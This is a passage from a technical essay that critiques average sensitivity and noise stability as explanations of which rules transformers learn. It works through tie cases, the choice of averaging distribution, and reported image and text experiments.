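Another defence is the more limited claim that sensitivity might decide only between rules that are equally easy to find, with ease of search deciding the rest. This is reasonable, but it makes sensitivity a tie-breaker, and testing it requires an independent measure of how easy each rule is to find. Bhattamishra and colleagues justify their choice of sensitivity partly by its mathematical relations to other complexity measures, such as degree and decision-tree depth (the number of bits one must read, in the worst case,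 to know the label). These relations do not help here, because the parity needs three bits and majority can need all 41, so decision-tree depth, like sensitivity, favours the parity.

### Two rules with the same sensitivity

Suppose that bits 3 and 9 are always equal in training and that the label equals their shared value. Copying bit 3 and copying bit 9 both fit the training data, and both rules have sensitivity 1 at every input. No refinement of sensitivity can distinguish them, because renumbering the positions turns one rule into the other. They also have the same degree, number of relevant bits and correlation with the label.

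For a network with real-valued outputs, low sensitivity favors an equal mix of the two rules over either rule alone. If the output is α times bit 3 plus (1 − α) times bit 9, its average sensitivity is α² + (1 − α)², which is lowest at α = 1/2. The network would then output 0 whenever the two bits differ, so it would give those strings no label.

A theorem by Vasudeva and colleagues has the same symmetry. It concerns the kernels that describe very wide transformers whose attention omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. In this setting, how fast the network learns a parity depends only on the number of bits in it, so the network learns bit 3 and bit 9 equally fast. The theorem also ranks odd-sized parities separately from even-sized ones. A single bit is at least as easy to learn as a 3-bit parity, but the theorem does not rank a single bit against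 a 2-bit parity, which is the choice in the frozen-bit example.

In a real transformer, only the position vectors, the attention mask or the random starting weights can break the tie. If only the starting weights mattered, about half of all training runs would copy each bit, so a consistent preference across runs would reveal a bias in the architecture. On text, Vasudeva and colleagues found that LSTMs are more sensitive to later tokens, while transformers trained from scratch were about equally sensitive to every token except the special one that starts each sequence. An LSTM would therefore probably copy bit 9, but it is harder to predict which bit a transformer would copy.

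A preference for low sensitivity does not favor either of two equally sensitive rules, so a tie does not refute it. But ties limit how often the preference is useful, because many natural ambiguities involve two equally simple cues that always occur together.

### The choice of inputs to average over

On the AND task, averaging sensitivity over the training examples instead of all strings reversed the ranking of the two rules. Correlated training bits can also reverse the ranking, even in an example with only three bits.

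Let the competing rules be "copy bit 1" and "take the majority of the three bits". They disagree only on 011 and 100, so both fit training data drawn from the other six strings. Suppose 000 and 111 together make up a share q of the training data, and the remaining four strings split the rest equally. Majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111 and 2 at the other four, so its average sensitivity over the training data is 2(1 − q).

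| Inputs in the average | Copy bit 1 | Majority | Less sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight strings equally | 1 | 1.5 | copy |
| The six training strings equally (q = 1/3) | 1 | 1.33 | copy |
| Training data with q = 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | majority |

The ranking changes at q = 1/2, and the first gradient step on a weighted sum of the bits happens to switch at the same point. In the training data, bit 1 has a correlation of 1 with the label, and bits 2 and 3 have a correlation of q each. On the string 011, bits 2 and 3 together outweigh bit 1 when 2q > 1, and the model then follows majority. In this example, sensitivity over the training data, unlike sensitivity over all strings, predicts the early behaviour of gradient training. The agreement may not last, because with enough training such a model tends towards the weights that separate the two labels by the widest margin, and those use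 only bit 1, whatever the value of q.

The sensitivity ranking of the 41-bit majority and the 3-bit parity is just as easy to reverse. If the training data excludes the strings that majority decides by a single vote, majority has sensitivity 0 on every training string, while the parity still has sensitivity 3.

Researchers average sensitivity over different inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled random bit strings. For images and text, Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity mainly on the training set, because they wanted to know which functions a model prefers on the data it learns from. The uniform average is useful because it includes the inputs on which competing rules differ, and it suits the Bayesian account, whose prior does not depend on the training data. But these reasons apply only where a uniform distribution makes sense. Nearly all random sequences of words are gibberish,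 and a language model's behaviour on them is weak evidence of the rule it follows on sentences.

### Sensitivity on images and text

To measure sensitivity beyond bit strings, Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to one token at a time and record how often the prediction changes. A token is a small square patch of an image or, for text, the vector that represents a word or part of a word. They avoid replacing tokens with random ones because a random token may be very different from the original, whereas flipping a bit is the smallest possible change to a string.

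They compared transformers with several kinds of convolutional network, ordinary feed-forward networks and LSTMs. The table gives the sensitivities after training.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | 0.083 to 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0098 | 0.045 to 0.056 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.019 | 0.034 |
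| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The transformer was less sensitive in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 this held at every noise level tested, and changing the transformer's depth or number of attention heads made little difference. Training with Adam instead of SGD raised its sensitivity only slightly. One of the convolutional networks, ConvMixer, also divides images into patches, so patches alone do not explain the gap. The text results differ from those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found no such gap on film reviews. They also added noise to word vectors, so the difference may come from the task or the amount of noise.

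These results extend the comparison between architectures, but they cannot show which of two rules a transformer will adopt. A rule such as "the review is positive if it contains the word *good*" gives an answer for every sequence of words, but not for a word vector with added noise, which usually corresponds to no word. Researchers can therefore use noise to measure the sensitivity of a trained network, but not the sensitivity of a rule before training. Replacing whole tokens, as Vasudeva and colleagues did in their experiment with sparse and frequent tokens, avoids this problem.

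The sensitivity gap between transformers and other architectures also depends on how noise is added to the input. When Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to one patch at a time on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ResNet-18 was more than 16 times as sensitive as the transformer. When they added weaker noise to the whole input at once, it was about twice as sensitive. On QQP, the ratio of the LSTM's sensitivity to the transformer's fell from 3 to 2.2. They conclude that one should perturb single tokens because this distinguishes transformers more clearly. That makes sense for telling architectures apart, but a measure chosen because it shows a larger gap gives weak evidence that transformers prefer low sensitivity in this particular sense.

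### Noise stability as an alternative

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proposes noise stability as a better measure than average sensitivity. Noise stability is the average product of a function's outputs on an input and on a copy with noise applied to the whole input. For binary inputs, each bit is kept with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn at random. Noise stability weights the squared Fourier coefficient of each k-bit parity by ρᵏ, so a k-bit parity has a stability of exactly ρᵏ. Average sensitivity weights the same squared coefficient by k. For real-valued inputs, the paper uses normally distributed noise and obtains a formula of the same form, so the definition doesn't require an equivalent of flipping a bit.

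The paper's empirical objection to average sensitivity is based on the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. In 256-token sequences, only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, where a token's influence is how strongly the output responds to small changes in its vector. The paper contrasts this with Friedgut's theorem, which it says allows up to 1,024 such tokens. The comparison is unfair to average sensitivity, because 1,024 is more than the number of tokens in the sequence, and no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. The concentration is still notable, because five such tokens have at least half of the total influence, and an average over positions does not show this.

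A fairer comparison uses each measure to put an upper bound on how much of a model's squared Fourier weight lies on terms of degree about 15 or more. Noise stability gave a smaller bound for all four models tested. For RoBERTa the bound was 0.02, compared with 0.19 from sensitivity, and for BERT it was 0.02, compared with 0.04. A smaller bound is more informative, but it describes the function a model has already learned and does not predict which function it will learn.

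The training experiments reward stability by adding a term to the loss. On parities of two or three bits with some wrong labels, this cut the training needed to generalise by about 35 per cent. On addition modulo 113, it cut the number of iterations from about 4,500 to 3,300. A small language model reached 70 per cent accuracy within 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000. The paper does not compare these gains with those from a similar reward for low average sensitivity, and none of the tasks has two competing rules.

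Stability and average sensitivity can both track progress that test accuracy does not show. When a transformer learned a sparse parity without the added term, its stability started high and began falling towards the parity's own value before the test error dropped. Vasudeva and colleagues had found a similar early signal on modular addition, where average sensitivity kept changing for thousands of epochs while test accuracy stayed low.

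Noise stability would not settle the hard cases above. Two copying rules both have stability ρ, so they still tie. Whether the 41-bit majority or the 3-bit parity is more stable depends on the amount of noise, according to an independent calculation.

| ρ | Bits flipped, on average | Stability of majority | Stability of 3-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
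| 0.5 | 10 | 0.338 | 0.125 |

The parity is more stable with about one flip per string, in line with average sensitivity, but majority is far more stable with ten flips. This is because the large parities in majority's expansion then contribute little, and most of its weight is on single bits. Gradient training also detects those single bits first, so noise stability at ρ = 0.5 agrees with the prediction that a transformer would learn majority. However, the theory gives no reason to choose that value, so a real test would have to fix ρ before training the network.
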